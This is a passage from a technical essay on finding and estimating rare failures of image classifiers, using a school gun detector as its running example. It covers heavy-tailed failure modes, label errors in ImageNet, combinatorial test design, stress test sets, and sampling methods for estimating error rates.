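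The formula is optimistic because it assumes that one example is enough to fix a whole failure mode, that no repair causes new failures, and that the images are independent draws from the deployment distribution, which consecutive frames from one camera are not. But it measures the right quantity, the total probability of the remaining failures rather than their number. A million remaining failure modes would be harmless if their probabilities added up to one in a trillion. *An Upper Bound on the Probability* (2026) similarly bases the decision to release software on the probability that a user meets a defect that testing missed.

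### A heavy tail of surprises

The two detectors are a variation on an example about self-driving cars from *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a talk Koopman (2018) gave at a NASA workshop. A car encounters a dangerous surprise once every million miles on average and is tested for a billion miles. Koopman put that distance at about 25 round trips on every road in the world. If there are 100 equally common kinds of surprise, each turns up about ten times in testing, and with luck the engineers fix them all. If there are 100,000 kinds, the engineers see only about 1 per cent of them, and fixing those raises the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

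Koopman calls such a long tail of surprises a heavy tail. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing*, he concluded that a heavy tail could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety by driving, finding failures and fixing them. This was then a conjecture, and the title of his slide on the real world's heavy tail ended in a question mark. He is much more confident in his 2026 essay, where he writes that companies spent tens of billions of dollars before realising that there were too many edge cases to catch them all. He adds that catching them all was never necessary, and that what matters is whether people will accept the risk from the rest. The world also keeps changing, so new modes appear that no earlier sample could have included.

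*What's Hard About Long Tails?* makes the same case against fixing problems one at a time. When a commenter objected that the big technology companies do this and still build extremely useful software, the author agreed, but replied that the software is full of bugs and that the companies survive because those bugs hardly ever kill anyone. A heavy tail is therefore a much bigger obstacle for a product that has to be very reliable to be useful.

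### The curse of rarity

*Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024) argues that the problem is hard because dangerous situations are rare in an environment with a huge number of variables, so nearly all the data contain almost no information about them. It also argues that people use "long tail" loosely, and that whether the distribution has one is "not essential". In self-driving perception, common cases often outnumber critical ones by more than a million to one, while the usual methods for rebalancing training data handle ratios below about a thousand to one. The problem gets worse as cars become safer, because they produce fewer failures to learn from.

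They support this with a theorem about training. At each step, the training procedure uses a batch of images to calculate the gradient, which describes how changing each weight would affect the objective, such as the loss. Because the batch is a random sample, the gradient is only an estimate, and its variance measures how much it would differ from batch to batch.

Liu and Feng divide the data into normal and critical cases and compare two estimates of the gradient. One averages over all n images in the batch. The other replaces the contribution of every normal image with zero but still divides by n. Let Y be one image's contribution to the gradient for one weight, let q be the probability that an image is critical, and let E stand for an average over all images. The theorem has two conditions:

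1. The contributions of normal images cancel out, so that their average is zero.
2. Y² is on average as large for critical images as for all images.

Under the first condition, both estimates are right on average. Leaving aside a factor of 1/n that they share, the variance using all the images is E[Y²] − E[Y]². Under the second condition, the variance using only critical images is qE[Y²] − E[Y]², which is at most q times as large. Therefore

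variance using all images ≥ (1/q) × variance using critical images only.

If one image in a million is critical, the ordinary estimate is at least a million times as variable. Liu and Feng describe the variance as growing exponentially with rarity, but they define rarity as −log₁₀ q, so the variance grows in inverse proportion to q.

The conditions fit an image classifier only loosely. Liu and Feng say the second holds best at the start of training, when the weights are random, but a gun detector still has a lot to learn from normal images then, so their contributions don't cancel. Later they may roughly cancel, but by then the detector gets most normal images right and they barely affect the gradient, while the critical images it gets wrong affect it strongly. If Y² is 100 times as large for critical images as for all images, the guaranteed factor falls from a million to 10,000. Liu and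 Feng say neither condition is strictly necessary in practice, and the theorem better suits their own example of training simulated vehicles to provoke crashes, where uneventful driving contains almost no useful information. The theorem also doesn't help find the critical images, since the better estimate starts from the same random batch and requires knowing which images are critical.

The residual-rate formula helps show what each side gets right. A third detector with a single failure mode of 1 in 10 million would have no tail, yet a tester would need 10 million images on average to see the failure once. Rarity alone makes a failure hard to find, as Liu and Feng say. But the third detector's failure rate is also only 1 in 10 million, which may be tolerable. The 100,000-mode detector is much riskier if its failures go unfound because it has so many modes of that size, which is Koopman's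 point.

Both sides think that ordinary driving is far too slow a way to find the failures that matter, and they have come to similar views about the goal. In *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (2025), He, Fan and colleagues, including Liu and Feng, distinguish the curse of rarity from the curse of dimensionality, in which the number of scenarios grows exponentially with the number of variables. They consider it impractical to prove that a complex system is safe in every scenario, and propose proving instead that its residual risk is below a set limit, such as the one in a billion per flight hour used for aircraft.

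### Whether pictures have long tails

There is good evidence that kinds of picture follow a long-tailed distribution. Zhu, Anguelov and Ramanan (2014), in *Capturing long-tail distributions of object subcategories*, counted objects in a large collection of scenes and found that a few, such as windows and people, were very common, while most, such as coffins and ziggurats, were rare. They also found this distribution within a single label, which matters more for a yes-or-no classifier. When they sorted pictures of buses and people by which parts of the object were visible, a few patterns covered many of the pictures, and many other patterns had only a few pictures each. They also had a program group pictures in whatever way gave the best recognition, and the group sizes were long-tailed even though nothing in the program favoured unequal groups.

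A classifier may handle rare kinds of picture well, but *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) uses a mathematical model to show how rarity can lead to failure. In the model, each class is a mixture of subpopulations, such as different species of bird seen from different angles, and the learner can't reliably label a subpopulation until it has seen an example. One illustration has 50,000 subpopulations, where the second is half as common as the first, the third is a third as common as the first, and so on. In a training set of 50,000 images, about 17 per cent are the only example of their subpopulation.

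The model implies that a good classifier has to memorise these single examples, meaning it gets them right only because they were in the training set. Some are useless oddities or have the wrong label, but others represent a subpopulation that will come up again, and one example isn't enough to tell which. A learner that ignored them all would have an error rate about 7 percentage points higher than necessary. With ten equally common classes, even the best possible learner would be wrong about 15 per cent of the time, because it would have to guess on subpopulations missing from its training set.

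Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested this by training thousands of networks on random subsets of standard image collections. By their measure, the networks substantially memorised about 32 per cent of the training images in ImageNet. Removing those images cut accuracy by about 3.4 per cent, slightly more than the 2.6 per cent lost when the same number of images were removed at random. For 1,298 test images, about 2.6 per cent of the test set, exactly one memorised training image made a large difference to whether the networks got the answer right. In most cases the two pictures visibly resembled each other. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, points out that it is less clear how far the theory extends to other kinds of data.

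### Would better generalisation make the list unnecessary?

Feldman's model assumes that a classifier cannot label a subpopulation it has never seen, but a good enough classifier might be able to. People often do this. A guard who had never seen a student in camouflage point a clarinet would probably recognise the clarinet, given a clear view. Liu and Feng note that people learn to drive in under a hundred hours, and list better generalisation among their possible solutions. A commenter on *What's Hard About Long Tails?* went further, arguing that an AI system that generalises well would be good at the long tail, or would at least learn as it went along.

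Some mathematical results support this. A network assigns each image an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar images. Uselis and colleagues considered networks in which the embedding for a combination is the sum of its parts, so that "red square" is "red" plus "square". They proved that, under some further conditions, training on two combinations for each value, such as "red" or "square", is enough to classify all the rest. With 100 colours and 100 shapes, 200 combinations would be enough to classify all 10,000. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) likewise suggests that a network can combine rare features it has memorised to handle combinations that were not in its training data.

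Actual networks have fallen well short of this. In experiments by Uselis and colleagues, networks trained from scratch developed a strong additive structure only after seeing more than about 75 per cent of the combinations. Large pretrained networks had some of this structure, with accuracy above 90 per cent on some properties but lower on others. Their training data also have gaps. LAION-400M, a huge collection of captioned web images, has few or no examples of many plausible pairings, such as "melted apple".

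*No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024) found that image models needed exponentially more examples of a concept for each equal gain in accuracy on it, and that they did poorly on a test set of rare concepts. Those models are now old, but *Seeing Clearly, Reasoning Confidently* (2026) still describes a sharp drop in performance on rare objects in models that combine image recognition with a language model. The difficult patient cases in *ClinEdge* also exposed recurring failures in leading models this year.

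Better generalisation would help a great deal even if it were imperfect, because one repair could fix many related failures. Suppose the 100,000 modes in the earlier example fall into 100 families of 1,000, and that fixing any member fixes its whole family. Each family then has a probability of 1 in 10,000. After 10,000 images the residual failure rate is 0.37 per cent instead of 0.999 per cent, and after 100,000 images it is 1 in 2.2 million. Whether real failures form such families has to be tested, for example by training a detector on drumsticks and then checking how it handles a clarinet.

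## Defining the task and building a test set that reaches rare cases

Before a team can look for failures, it has to decide which answers count as wrong. The makers of a gun detector need to decide whether "gun" includes a toy pistol, a police officer's holstered pistol, a rifle on a film poster, or a pistol visible only in a mirror. The dispute over the clarinet in Oviedo was partly about what the label meant.

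Such questions are hard to settle in one sitting. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) describe relabelling the 50,000 ImageNet pictures that researchers normally use for testing. They had studied the dataset's problems beforehand and expected to write reliable guidelines at the start, but their seven annotators kept running into questions like "is a toy gun a toy (or a gun)?", and the guidelines changed repeatedly. The team eventually added a tag for toys, drawings and other imitations, and another for reflections. It also stopped asking annotators to label every visible object, because whether they labelled an object only a few dozen pixels across depended on how hard they looked.

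A school's team could do the same on a smaller scale by labelling a few hundred frames before it finalises the rules. If it tags toys, reflections and objects too small to identify, it can change the rules for them later without relabelling everything. Frames on which careful people disagree also need their own tag, because forcing a yes or no on them would make the detector look wrong half the time.

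The specification should also describe the conditions the classifier will work in, including the cameras, the lighting and the smallest object it has to recognise. The district said the gunman at Antioch High School was too far from the cameras. Agreeing on a minimum object size in pixels beforehand would have made it easier to decide whether the detector or the camera plan had failed.

Finally, the team has to say how serious each kind of error is. The car industry's safety standard, as Lohn describes it, rates a hazard by its severity, how often people are exposed to it and how easily someone can control it. A hazard falls in the strictest category only if it gets the worst rating on all three. A false gun alarm can end with armed police running at a teenager, so it is severe, and false alarms are likely to be frequent. A school can therefore do most by making false alarms easier to control,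 for example by making sure that a cancelled alert reaches everyone who saw the original.

Costs also affect the threshold. Suppose the school considers one missed gun as bad as R false alarms, and the probability that an image shows a gun is p. Staying silent has an expected cost of pR and raising the alarm has an expected cost of 1 − p, so the detector should raise the alarm when

p > 1 / (1 + R).

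If R is 999, that means any probability above 0.1 per cent. A classifier's score is often not a true probability, so the formula doesn't give the threshold directly. But if nobody chooses R explicitly, an engineer who picks a threshold implicitly chooses R for the school.

### Wrong labels that look like classifier errors

A vague specification leads to apparent mistakes by the classifier later. In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) reviewed all 676 apparent mistakes that a large network made on a set of ImageNet pictures. The title refers to a picture of an unbaked bagel that was labelled "dough" but that the network called a bagel. A panel of five researchers examined the mistakes using a labelling guide, other pictures of the same class and web searches. In one case, the network had answered "taxi" for a car whose only obvious sign of being a taxi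 was its yellow colour. The panel identified the city from a bridge in the background, found that taxis there were the same model, and accepted the answer.

The panel decided that 298 of the 676, or 44 per cent, were not clear errors, because the network's answer was right or debatable or the original label was wrong. This reassessment raised the network's measured accuracy from 96.3 to 97.9 per cent. The other 378 were real mistakes, and the panel called about 41 per cent of them "major", meaning obvious to a person who understands the classes. In one of these, the network mistook pieces of dough for a jigsaw puzzle. The mistakes were spread across many pairs of classes. Even the two most frequently confused pairs came up only five times each, so collecting more pictures of a few classes would not have fixed many mistakes.

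Newer models are tested on the same bad labels. Volkov and colleagues found that about 12 per cent of ImageNet's test labels were wrong, that a third of the pictures showed more than one class, and that 3.8 per cent showed none. On the pictures that did show a class, correcting the labels raised the accuracy of GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model, from 72.5 to 77.6 per cent. EVA-02, which had trained on ImageNet's own labels, gained only 0.05 points, probably because it had learned ImageNet's labelling habits along with its classes. A gun detector's test score could be misleadingly high for the same reason if the same careless annotators labelled its training and test images.

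Wrong labels are most concentrated among the images that classifiers get wrong, which are the ones that matter most to a team looking for failures. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, found 1,892 ImageNet test images that 66 classifiers all got wrong. Among those on which Volkov and colleagues' annotators reached a definite verdict, 61 per cent had a wrong label, compared with 11.1 per cent of the whole set. Only 11 per cent were truly hard, with a correct label and a single labelled object.

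The arithmetic behind this is simple. Let π be the share of all images with a wrong label, c the share of those that the classifier seems to get wrong, and f the share of all images that it seems to get wrong. Then

share of apparent errors that have a wrong label = πc / f.

If 1 per cent of a school's test frames are mislabelled, and its detector disagrees with 90 per cent of those wrong labels and 2 per cent of all labels, then 45 per cent of its apparent errors are labelling errors. This share grows as the detector improves, because the detector disagrees with fewer labels overall. In CIFAR-10, 0.8 per cent of test pictures are mislabelled, but Guo found that they made up about half of the pictures that several of the best classifiers all apparently misclassified. A team looking for errors that occur once in a million frames will see mostly labelling errors if one in a thousand of its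 labels is wrong.

The remedy is to have someone relabel every apparent error without seeing the detector's output. This still misses images where the output matches a wrong label, so the team should also recheck a random sample of the apparent successes.

Test images can also leak into the training set. Vasudevan and colleagues found that 797 ImageNet test images had exact copies in the training set, each under a different label. They also found many near copies, such as pictures from the same photo shoot. Security footage consists almost entirely of near copies, so a school's team should split its data by camera and by day rather than by frame.

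### Where candidate conditions come from

Once the labels are reliable, the team can decide what to photograph. A hazard and operability analysis (HAZOP), a method that began in the chemical industry, can help them find ideas systematically. Engineers divide a system into parts, list the quantities that describe each part, and combine every quantity with guide words such as "no", "more", "part of" and "where else". They then ask what each combination could mean and what harm it could do.

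In *CV-HAZOP*, Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues applied this to computer vision. They divided the path from scene to answer into seven parts: light sources, the medium the light passes through, single objects, groups of objects, the camera's optics, its electronics and the algorithm. Pairing 52 quantities with 17 guide words gave 884 combinations. Some had several meanings, so after a year of work the team had 947 entries. One entry is an object with both shiny and dull surfaces, where glare can interfere with recognition. Testing that entry might have made the Kenwood alert less surprising to an engineer, if the object's reflection did contribute to it.

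In a trial on software that judges distance from a pair of images, six experts found 289 of the entries relevant. They then searched three standard test sets for these hazards. The set with the most, a collection of street scenes, contained only 76 of them. In the two indoor test sets, six programs had error rates 1.15 to 1.97 times as high in the areas marked as hazardous as in the images as a whole.

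The checklist covers light and cameras much better than it covers human behavior, and no entry would have suggested a dress-up day in a band room. Zendel and colleagues don't consider it final, and it has since grown. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (2022) counts 1,470 entries and selects 954 as relevant to changes in an image, but it works through only eight such changes.

Incident records can supply cases that the checklist leaves out, though they seldom include missed guns. It is best to describe each incident as a set of properties, so the Kenwood alert would be recorded as "small object protruding from a hand at hip level" rather than "chip bag".

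Interviews can reveal conditions that have not yet caused an incident. The band teacher, the drama teacher and the caretaker know what people carry down the corridors and on which days. In *Faulty or Ready?*, Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2023) also recommend involving people who know the setting, because they can describe difficult cases from experience. The team can then turn each condition into a requirement for the test set, such as a minimum number of pictures of instruments in their cases. For self-driving cars, Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues (2025) describe a formal process of this kind, aligned with the ISO/PAS 8800 guidelines.

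### Covering every pair

Ten factors with five values each have nearly ten million combinations, which is too many to photograph. But a test set can feasibly cover every pair of values from two different factors. There are 45 ways to choose two factors and 25 combinations of their values, which makes 1,125 pairs. Each image covers 45 pairs, so at least 25 images are necessary, and about 50 well-chosen ones are enough.

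There is good evidence that this works for ordinary software. *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, a page from the US standards agency NIST, reports that in studies between 1999 and 2004, one or two parameters caused most failures. Progressively fewer failures needed three or more, and almost none needed more than six.

Testing every pair of values can miss a failure that depends on three. Suppose a detector raises a false alarm only when an object is shiny, held at the hip and in poor light. The 50 images might show a shiny object at the hip in daylight, a shiny object held overhead in poor light, and a dull object at the hip in poor light, but never all three conditions together. The detector would then classify all three of these images correctly. There are 15,000 combinations of three values and each image includes 120, so 50 images can cover at most 40 per cent. Covering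 all of them takes at least 125 images. NIST suggests testing combinations of four to six factors for strong assurance, which would take at least 625 images for four factors and 15,625 for six.

Classifiers probably need more images than this, because a combination of conditions may cause errors only some of the time. If a detector misses 30 per cent of pistols under some pair of conditions, a test with one picture has a 70 per cent chance of missing the problem. With ten different pictures, the chance falls to about 3 per cent. It is unclear whether NIST's six-factor limit applies to classifiers, because they can combine weak evidence from many parts of a picture.

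The method can also check an existing test set. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines coverage as the share of valid combinations that appear in a set, where "valid" excludes impossible ones such as snow in a windowless corridor. If the team has tagged its images, a short program can list the missing pairs.

A test set built this way will not show how often the detector fails in use, because it includes rare conditions about as often as common ones. In experiments reported in *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems* (2024), the test images became less like the training data as the rule tightened from pairs to sets of three and four. The team therefore needs a separate random sample of real footage to measure the failure rate.

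### What ready-made stress sets can reveal

Researchers have published several test sets harder than ImageNet's. A team that starts from a pretrained network can use them to look for general weaknesses before taking its own photographs.

| Set | How researchers built it | What a low score can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | Repeated ImageNet's collection procedure to get 10,000 new pictures | Good results that depended on the original test pictures |
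| ObjectNet | Photographed objects with controlled backgrounds and viewpoints | Reliance on usual surroundings and angles |
| ImageNet-C | Applied 75 computer-generated distortions to existing pictures | Sensitivity to damaged images |
| ImageNet-A | Kept 7,500 real photographs that a standard network got wrong | Failures on unaltered pictures of familiar things |
| ImageNet-O | Kept 2,000 pictures of things outside the 1,000 classes that the network confidently put in one | Confidence about unknown objects |

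All models scored lower on ImageNet-V2 than on the original ImageNet. But a fresh sample collected in the same way has few rare cases, like the original. ImageNet-C makes it easy to find the cause of an error, because the team can compare the same picture before and after it was distorted. However, it covers only distortions that somebody thought to program, and networks trained on some distortions tend to do badly on new ones.

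ImageNet-A comes closest to a collection of long-tail failures. To build it, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, downloaded huge numbers of pictures and filtered them with two versions of a network called ResNet-50. They discarded a picture if the networks got any of ten crops of it right, or if either gave the correct class more than 15 per cent confidence. For dragonflies, they started with 81,413 pictures, cut them to a shortlist of 1,452 and picked 80 by hand. The remaining pictures showed many kinds of failure. One classifier was 99.94 per cent sure that a candle was a jack-o'-lantern, though the picture contained no pumpkin. Different frames of a swimming alligator were classified as a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel.

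DenseNet-121, which was not used to select the images, got only about 2 per cent of ImageNet-A right, roughly 90 percentage points below its usual accuracy. On ImageNet-O, it was close to chance at telling unknown objects from known ones. These results are now out of date. Volkov and colleagues compared the answers of GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2-g, a model trained to match images with text. Their figures imply that both models gave the official answer on about 40 per cent of ImageNet-A, 58 per cent of ObjectNet and 60 per cent of ImageNet-V2. Each model's score must be at least that high, and the best scores are probably much higher, since GPT-5.4 is fairly weak at choosing among ImageNet's exact class names.

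Some of the remaining errors are in the labels. Guo had one person label a sample of ImageNet-A without seeing any model's answers, and 10 per cent of the official labels in the clear cases were wrong. Guo also cites an inspection of ImageNet-O that found an object from the known classes in 20 per cent of the pictures, so a confident answer on those pictures may well be correct. The labels are worse in ImageNet-Hard, a later collection of failures. In 2026 the best of 103 public classifiers scored 62.5 per cent on the half that came from ImageNet, and about half of that classifier's errors were on pictures for which the benchmark accepted no correct answer.

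Even a perfect score on ImageNet-A would be weak evidence about a new classifier's rare failures, because its pictures were chosen for fooling ResNet-50 and a better network makes different mistakes. When Vasudevan and colleagues compared their first network with a more accurate one, the second corrected 209 of the first one's mistakes but made 170 apparent mistakes on pictures the first had got right. On review, the panel excused nearly half of these, which still leaves dozens of new failures. A score can also rise because a network has already seen the material. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that ImageNet-O becomes trivial for a network trained on the larger collection it came from. For a school, the more basic problem is that none of these sets samples what its students carry or how those things look on its cameras.

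### How practitioners look for failures

Balayn and colleagues interviewed 18 people who build machine-learning systems to find out how they decide whether an image classifier is ready. Each considered the same invented case. A company wants to tell blind people which room they are in, and an intern has trained a classifier on pictures from a web search. The pictures were mostly bright and professional, while the users would take ordinary snapshots at home. The researchers had also planted shortcuts in the pictures, such as a television in every living room and no other kind of room.

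Most participants began with a table of which rooms the classifier confused and worked on the most common errors. Two experienced participants began with the rarest errors because they thought those would be the most informative. Only two of the 18 worried about differences such as darker photographs, and only six about unknown unknowns. Three quarters of the more experienced participants discussed searching for hidden failures only after the interviewer prompted them. Participants often had a theory about why an error occurred, but only three proposed to test it directly, for example by masking part of a picture and checking whether the score changed. The others mostly planned to change something, retrain and see whether the results improved.

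The sample was small, and an hour's conversation about an invented product may not reflect what people do at work, where they have the code and more time. The interviews also predate today's tools. Still, few participants pointed out that the training pictures were unlike the ones users would take, even though the brief strongly hinted at it.

The participants also did not agree on when to stop. One wanted accuracy above 95 per cent because blind people's safety was at stake, while another would have asked what the business was happy with. The second would also accept an error on an unusual bathroom because "there are one out of 1,000,000". That may be reasonable for a phone app with a few thousand users, but in the hypothetical school system, something seen in one frame in a million would occur 821 times a day.

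## Sampling unlabelled images for likely errors

A test set built from a checklist covers only conditions that somebody thought of. The school's cameras record millions of unlabelled frames, and some show conditions that nobody would have thought to list. People can label perhaps a few thousand of these frames, so the team has to pick ones that the detector probably gets wrong, without knowing the correct labels.

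### Signs of a possible error

The detector's own score is the easiest signal to obtain. A frame that scores close to the threshold is usually more likely to be an error than one that scores far from it, so the team can label the closest ones first. This finds blurred pistols and phones that look a little like pistols. *Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (2025) uses the same idea in a method where experts label the images on which a model is least certain. The method guarantees, with a chosen probability, that the share of wrong labels in the whole collection stays below a chosen limit. The limit would have to be very low for a good detector. At a limit of 1 per cent, a million frames could include 10,000 wrong labels, while a detector that is wrong once in a thousand frames would make only 1,000 errors.

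Disagreement between models is a second sign of a likely error. In *Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining*, Jiang, Najibi and colleagues (2022) at the self-driving company Waymo trained five vehicle detectors that differed only in their random starting weights, and calculated the variance of the five scores for each object. If three detectors give an object 0.9 and two give it 0.1, the variance is about 0.15. If all five wrongly give an object 0.95, the variance is zero and the error is missed. Disagreement finds errors that depend on random variation in training, but not errors that all the models share.

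Models also disagree for different reasons. Some objects are too far away or too well hidden for more training to help, while others are clearly visible but rare in the training data. Jiang and colleagues wanted the rare objects, so they discarded any object that was more than 50 metres away or that the car's laser scanner had hit only a few times.

If the team has old labels, it can also look for frames where several models' predictions differ from the label, but it will often find bad labels rather than model errors, as in Guo's ImageNet experiments.

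A third signal is distance from the training data, which engineers measure between embeddings. Jiang and colleagues took the embedding of each vehicle from inside their detector and trained a second network, called a normalizing flow, to estimate how densely the known vehicles fill each region of the embedding space. The rareness of an object with embedding x is then

rareness = −log p(x),

where p(x) is the estimated density. Earlier researchers had applied such networks directly to pixels and found that they often gave strange images a higher density than ordinary ones. With embeddings, the rarest objects in Waymo's data included flatbed trailers, a truck's loading ramp and a motorcycle underneath a trailer. A few were ordinary labelling mistakes.

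To compare the signals, the researchers used each one to choose 1,268 vehicles from unlabelled footage and counted how many were over 7 metres long.

| How the researchers chose vehicles | Share over 7 metres |
|---|---|
| At random | 2.6% |
| Disagreement among five detectors | 13.7% |
| Disagreement, leaving out distant and barely scanned vehicles | 24.6% |
| Distance from the training data | 30.6% |
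| Distance, leaving out the same vehicles | 31.9% |

Distance did best, but large vehicles made up nearly 4 per cent of all vehicles in the dataset, so the comparison is weak evidence about things that occur once in a million frames. Distance can also flag images that are new but harmless. The density network assigned lower probability to footage from Kirkland, a mostly rainy area missing from the training data, and frames from a newly installed school camera might all look unusual too. Distance can also miss errors, because a clarinet that the detector confuses with a rifle may well have an embedding in the middle of the rifle embeddings.

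Comparing consecutive video frames can expose likely errors. If a camera records one frame a second, and the detector reports a gun in a student's hand at 10:02:05 and 10:02:07 but not at 10:02:06, either it made a mistake or something briefly hid the object. Such flickers reveal errors caused by motion blur or an awkward angle, but not steady errors, such as a clarinet that the detector mistakes for a rifle in all 60 frames of a minute. Steady errors may matter more. Liu and Feng point out that, for cars, one misclassified frame may do no harm, while a run of them can be dangerous, and that such runs are even rarer.

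The last signal doesn't depend on the detector. An image-text model computes embeddings for both phrases and pictures, and is trained on captioned images to place each picture close to its caption. Once the team has computed an embedding for every frame, someone can type "student holding a clarinet", rank the frames by their closeness to the phrase and label the top few hundred. This can find errors on which the detector is completely confident. But somebody has to think of the phrase, although people can refine it after seeing the results. "Small object sticking out slightly beyond the fingers" is probably too subtle for such a search, and image-text models also perform poorly on some rare concepts. The results don't give an error rate either, since the team can't infer the number of clarinets in the pool from the number near the top of the ranking.

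### Half the errors among the unsuspicious frames

Suppose the team uses some of these signals to flag 10,000 frames in a pool of 1,000,000. The detector is wrong on 5 per cent of the flagged frames and 0.05 per cent of the other 990,000. The team doesn't know these rates and can label 1,000 frames.

If the team labels 1,000 images at random from the whole pool, it will find one error on average. If it labels 500 from each group, it will find about 25, nearly all of them flagged, which is much better if it wants examples to study. But the flagged group contains 500 errors and the unflagged group 495, so almost half of the errors are in the group where the team will probably find none.

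The team can't simply divide 25 errors by 1,000 labels, because that gives an error rate of 2.5 per cent when the true rate is 0.0995 per cent. It has to weight each group by its share of the pool. If it finds a errors in the flagged sample and b in the other,

estimated error rate = 0.01 × a/500 + 0.99 × b/500.

Each flagged error stands for 20 errors in the pool and each unflagged error for 1,980. Averaged over many repetitions, the estimate is 500 + 495 = 995 errors, which is the correct total. This is the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, which weights every labelled image by one over its chance of selection. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023), which proposes the same approach for online comments, notes that a poor flagging classifier makes the estimate less efficient but can't bias it.

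An estimate that is right on average can still be badly wrong on a particular occasion. About 78 per cent of the time, the 500 unflagged frames contain no errors, and the team estimates a rate of roughly 0.05 per cent, half the truth. The rest of the time they contain at least one, and the estimate jumps to about 0.25 per cent or higher. The standard error, which measures the typical size of such misses, is

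√(0.01² × p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + 0.99² × p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂),

where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates and n₁ and n₂ the numbers of labels.

| Labels | Errors found, on average | Standard error (true rate 0.0995%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 at random | 1 | 0.100 points |
| 500 flagged, 500 unflagged | 25 | 0.099 points |
| 90 flagged, 910 unflagged | 5 | 0.077 points |

The even split finds 25 times as many errors as random sampling but estimates the error rate no more precisely. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the unflagged group, and the even split puts only half its labels there. The bottom row shows Neyman allocation, the best possible split for estimating the rate. It gives each group labels in proportion to the group's size times the standard deviation of its errors, √(p(1 − p)), where p is the group's error rate.

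Neyman allocation requires a guess at the error rates, and a bad guess can put the labels in the wrong groups. A team that trusted its flags completely would set p₂ to zero, label no unflagged frames and never learn about half of the errors. Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024) met a milder version of this problem in *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation*, when they used a model's predictions to divide the labels. On one dataset the formula gave too few labels to the images on which the model was most confident, though its accuracy on them varied considerably. They recommend dividing labels in proportion to group size unless the predictions are well calibrated, meaning that about 90 per cent of answers given with 90 per cent confidence are right. With ten groups based on predicted accuracy, the gain in precision over random sampling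 ranged from none on some datasets to about tenfold on others.

The usual 95 per cent confidence interval, about two standard errors either side of the estimate, fails here. If the unflagged sample has no errors, the formula treats that group's error rate as known to be exactly zero, and the interval runs from about 0.03 to 0.07 per cent. That range excludes the true rate, so the interval contains the true rate less than a quarter of the time. Even with five expected errors, *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Intervals for Naive Rare-Event Estimators* (2023) found that such intervals contained the true value only 85.8 per cent of the time.

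A more reliable calculation uses exact binomial probabilities. If the team finds 25 errors among the 500 flagged frames, the flagged group plausibly contains between 330 and 730 errors. If it finds none among 500 unflagged frames, the error rate there could still be as high as 0.6 per cent, or about 5,900 errors. The team can therefore say that the detector makes at least a few hundred errors on the pool and perhaps more than 6,000.

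Narrowing this range takes many more labels. According to *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events* (2021), estimating a rate of one in a million to within half its value takes roughly 16 to 18 million images, enough to contain 16 to 18 errors. To reach the same precision, the team would have to label about 32,000 to 36,000 unflagged frames.

*Behavioral event detection and rate estimation for autonomous vehicle evaluation* (2023) describes how Waymo counts undesirable driving events. Algorithms tuned to miss as few events as possible first flag candidates, and up to several tiers of increasingly expert reviewers then check a sample of them. The statistics assume that the algorithms miss nothing. The paper explains that it is difficult to do better because someone would have to find a few missed events in a very large collection of uneventful driving. It also says that the event types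 that matter most occur fewer than five to ten times in the data. In the school example, the same assumption would give an estimate of 500 errors when there are 995.

### Searching where the detector is confident

If the team flags frames by low confidence, the 495 errors it misses are the ones the detector made with high confidence, known as unknown unknowns. Labelling further down the list hardly helps, because a misclassified umbrella that scores 0.99995 comes near the end, along with huge numbers of frames the detector gets right.

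In *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016) used the score differently, looking for errors only among images that a classifier had confidently put in one class. In their image experiment, they trained classifiers to tell cats from dogs using pictures in which all the dogs were black and none of the cats were. A classifier could separate these by colour alone, and would then confidently call a white dog a cat.

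The method first uses a program to partition the images into groups with similar visual features and similar confidence scores. The program also attaches a short description to each group, so that a person can see that one consists of, say, white chihuahuas. If the classifier is wrong about one image in a group, it is probably wrong about others for the same reason.

The method then treats the groups as a bandit problem, named after a gambler who faces a row of slot machines ("one-armed bandits") with unknown payouts. The gambler has to balance playing the machine that has paid best so far against trying others that might pay more. Here each group is a machine, a play is one human label, and finding a confident error is a win. After labelling one image from every group, the program repeatedly chooses the group with the highest value of

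average reward so far + √(2 log n / nᵢ),

where nᵢ is the number of labels spent on group i and n is the total. The second term is large for groups that have had few labels, so the program keeps returning to them occasionally. Unlike a slot machine, a group runs out of images, so the researchers reduced the weight of older results as the group shrank.

The program labelled white chihuahuas until there were none left, and often chose brown dogs. It labelled fewer white cats, which the classifier mostly got right. Overall it did better than choosing images at random, by low confidence or by distance from the training images, even though, unlike the distance methods, it had no access to the training set.

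This is decent evidence that exploring by group works when errors are plentiful and clustered. The researchers had removed every white and brown dog from the training set, and they let the program label 20 per cent of the images it searched. Labelling the same share of the school's unflagged frames would require 198,000 labels.

Long-tail errors are harder to find. As a favourable case, suppose the program divides the 990,000 unflagged frames into 1,000 groups of 990, and all 495 errors fall in one group. Labelling one frame from each group has a 50 per cent chance of finding an error, only slightly better than the 39 per cent chance from labelling 1,000 unflagged frames at random. Grouping helps more after the first error is found, because about half of the remaining frames in that group are errors too. If the errors are spread evenly across the groups, grouping never helps. Lakkaraju and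 colleagues acknowledge this, and also assume that the available features can distinguish errors from successes. That assumption should be safer with today's embeddings, which are far richer than the image fragments they used.

### Active testing

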